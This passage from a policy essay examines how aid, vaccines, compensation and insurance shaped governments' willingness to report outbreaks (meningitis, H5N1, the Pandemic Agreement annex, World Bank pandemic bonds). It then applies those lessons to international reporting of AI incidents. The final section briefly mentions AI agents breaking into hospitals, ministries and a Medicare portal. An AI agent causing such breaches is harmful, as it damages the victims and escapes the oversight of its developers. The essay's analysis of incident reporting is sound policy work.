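Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded which of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases each year, and compared the yearly changes before 1988, under the Saudi rules, and under the vaccine program. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting fell by 5.0 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules and rose by 6.2 points a year under the vaccine program, or about three countries a year in each case.

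Something else might have changed how African governments reported disease, so the researchers also looked at measles, which neither policy affected. Measles reporting showed no significant change in trend. Compared with measles reporting, the effect of the Saudi rules shrinks to 3.4 points and is only weakly significant, while the effect of the vaccine program remains strong at 6.6 points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that help encourages reports than that restrictions discourage them.

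Reporting changed most in countries outside the "meningitis belt," a group of 21 countries with frequent epidemics. In earlier years, belt countries had reported on average about four and a half times as many cases as the others. The researchers think a country with few past cases could stay silent without arousing suspicion, whereas nobody would have believed a belt country that suddenly reported no meningitis.

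This pattern also helps rule out other explanations. If vaccinating pilgrims had reduced the disease itself, reports should have fallen sharply in the belt too. The WHO standardized meningitis reporting when the vaccine program began, but that should have improved reporting most in belt countries, and reports rose more outside the belt.

The researchers still caution that an observational study cannot prove cause. Their measure also shows only whether a country reported any cases during a year, not how soon. The countries with the most meningitis, where an early warning would save the most lives, responded least.

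A second study suggests that the help was worth having. *The Epidemic Effect* (Archibong, Annan and Ekhator-Mobayode, 2020), a draft paper on eight countries in Africa's meningitis belt, found that an unexpected surge of meningitis reduced a district's economic activity by up to 14.2 percent in years when the WHO declared no epidemic. In years when it declared one, a surge raised activity by up to 2.9 percent, probably because donors sent more aid. The aid had drawbacks, since evaluators gave lower ratings to health projects approved in those years, and children born in affected districts were less likely to get tuberculosis and polio vaccines.

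### Indonesia's bird flu samples

A country may stop cooperating if it gets nothing in return. Indonesia, hit hard by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO in late 2006. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied, and the WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified viruses without the source countries' consent. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) describes Indonesia's complaint that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the resulting vaccines.

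Indonesia claimed the samples as its sovereign property. The United States replied that withholding them would violate the revised health regulations. Those regulations require states to give the WHO "public health information" but do not expressly require them to share samples. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six countries, including Indonesia, a total of $18 million for vaccine production and a stockpile, but the dispute continued. Indonesia shared no samples for most of that year and only partly resumed sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

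Indonesia refused openly, so this was not concealment. But in June 2008 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, also stopped announcing human cases promptly. "How does it help us to announce these deaths?" she asked (CIDRAP, *Indonesia quits offering prompt notice of H5N1 cases*). Two weeks later Indonesia officially notified the WHO of two deaths that the media had already reported (CIDRAP, *Indonesia confirms 2 recent avian flu deaths*, 2008).

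The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Manufacturers that receive potentially pandemic flu viruses through the WHO's network agree in advance to provide something in return, such as vaccines, medicines or licenses. The framework does not cover other diseases, and a government can bargain with a sample only while nobody else has one. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that in 2016 Brazil's own benefit-sharing laws held up foreign access to Zika samples until the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could get it there.

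### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members tried to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. A committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Article 12, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing." In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make about 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

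The details belong in an unfinished annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature without it. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by up to a year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame rich countries for refusing to require binding contracts whenever a company gets access to a pathogen. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has called them a "transactional approach." According to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Indonesia replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

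The timing of warnings has become part of this bargaining. Many countries, especially rich ones, want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, since scientists may find such a pathogen in a remote place where it threatens nobody. One delegate from a developing country said their side could not accept a duty to share pathogens while rich countries refused to share benefits early in an outbreak (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*).

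A ninth round of talks ended on November 13, 2026, with progress but no agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March. Negotiators aim to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that the United States took no part in the final talks on the main agreement and will not be bound by it.

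Even a finished annex might do little to encourage a country to report the first cases of an outbreak. The guaranteed 20 percent applies only after a pandemic emergency has begun, and the WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. A country that hid the first cases could therefore receive as much as one that reported them. The meningitis program gave a much stronger incentive because a country had to report its own outbreak to get vaccine.

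### Insurance that paid too late

The World Bank tried to make outbreak aid automatic. In 2017 it sold bonds and related contracts that could provide up to $425 million for poor countries. Investors earned interest but would lose some or all of their money if a large enough outbreak occurred.

According to *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), an insurance payment could be considered only 12 weeks after an outbreak began, and only if at least two countries had at least 20 deaths each. By July 2019, Ebola had killed about 1,700 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo but only a few in neighboring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. For COVID-19, it released $195.84 million to 64 countries on April 27, 2020, almost four months after China announced the outbreak. The World Bank did not renew the scheme.

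These conditions gave governments almost no reason to warn early. A government that reported its first cases and contained them would get nothing from the insurance, while one that reported late would still qualify if enough people died. A separate cash fund, which did not depend on a death toll, worked better and paid $61.4 million toward two Ebola outbreaks in Congo.

### Paying for reports without paying for outbreaks

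Rewards can also encourage false reports. When China punished provinces for exceeding a ceiling on accidental deaths, many reported totals just below it. If aid depends on the number of cases passing a threshold, officials are tempted to report slightly too many. Vaccines are a safer reward than cash because a country without the disease has little use for them.

Help may also make governments less careful. The magazine Resources (2009) describes a model by Malani and Laxminarayan in which countries that can control outbreaks well, on their own or with foreign help, look harder for disease but do less to prevent it. The same model supports making sanctions proportional to the size of an outbreak when a country reports it. A government that waited would then face heavier sanctions.

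The US government similarly pays poultry farmers for birds it orders destroyed because of bird flu, but not for birds the virus has already killed. Suppose a farmer has 10,000 birds worth $5 each. The farmer would receive $47,500 by reporting after 500 have died, but only $20,000 by waiting until 6,000 have died. Paying more than the market price would give farmers a reason to welcome infection, and even a fair price may make them careless. Since the end of 2024, some American farms have had to pass an audit of their precautions to qualify for further payments.

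Without compensation, a farmer who suspects bird flu may lose less by quickly selling or hiding the flock than by reporting it. During Egypt's outbreaks from 2006 onward, many families who expected no payment hid their birds from culling teams.

But money does not remove every reason for silence. The Netherlands compensates farmers for culled animals, yet Think Global Health reports that Dutch farmers were reluctant to report animal diseases because they feared blame. One advantage of compensation over most international aid is that it goes directly to the person who sees the first sick animal.

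### What could others offer after an AI incident?

Four kinds of help could make an AI warning worth sending. Most existing proposals treat them as good practice, not as rewards for reporting.

| Possible offer | Who has proposed something similar | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic help | GovAI, which wants independent investigations of serious incidents | Investigators may see secrets |
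| Fixes for exposed systems | OpenAI, which promised affected parties immediate notice and regular updates | The developer may not know every system its agents reached |
| Early access to defensive tools | Apparently nobody, as a reward for reporting | The same tools may help attackers |
| A promise of warning in return | Bessent, and the undated memo that proposes reports within 48 hours | Each side must trust the other to reciprocate |

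Forensic help is the least likely to attract false reports, because investigators would soon discover that an incident was invented. Access to defensive tools is more likely to attract them, since a government would want the tools whether or not anything had happened. But the tools can be valuable to a real victim, such as Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese model to investigate the July breach.

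Help would have to come fast. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, countries spend less on looking for diseases that spread very quickly, because finding them does less good. An AI agent can do its damage within hours, so governments would need to agree on the help beforehand. The World Bank's insurance also shows why help should depend on a credible early report rather than the amount of damage.

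A leading AI power may need little outside help. The United States and China have their own specialists, and their companies hold the records that investigators would need. Foreign helpers could also learn how a model works or how its developer secures it. Raising the value of help from 10 to 40 lowered the reporting threshold, the chance of exposure needed for a government to report, from 47 to 28 percent. If the government also lost 30 because the helpers learned secrets, the threshold would return to 47 percent.

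A rival could reduce this problem by sending information that the other side's engineers can use themselves, such as a list of systems an agent has attacked or instructions for closing a security hole. Software would be harder to accept, because the recipient might suspect that it contained a backdoor for spies. A warning in return is probably the most useful thing either power could offer, since neither can get it from its own companies.

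Smaller states have more to gain from help and usually less to hide. They are more likely to report an attack on their own networks than the failure of a model they built. Services Australia quickly confirmed the weakness in its Medicare portal once its staff had read OpenAI's email, but a state with fewer specialists would need more help to do the same.

Smaller states may also have something to trade, because when an agent breaks into a hospital or a ministry, the victim's logs could contain evidence missing from the developer's own records. If developers used those logs to improve their products and gave nothing back, the victims' governments might withhold them, as Indonesia did with its virus samples.
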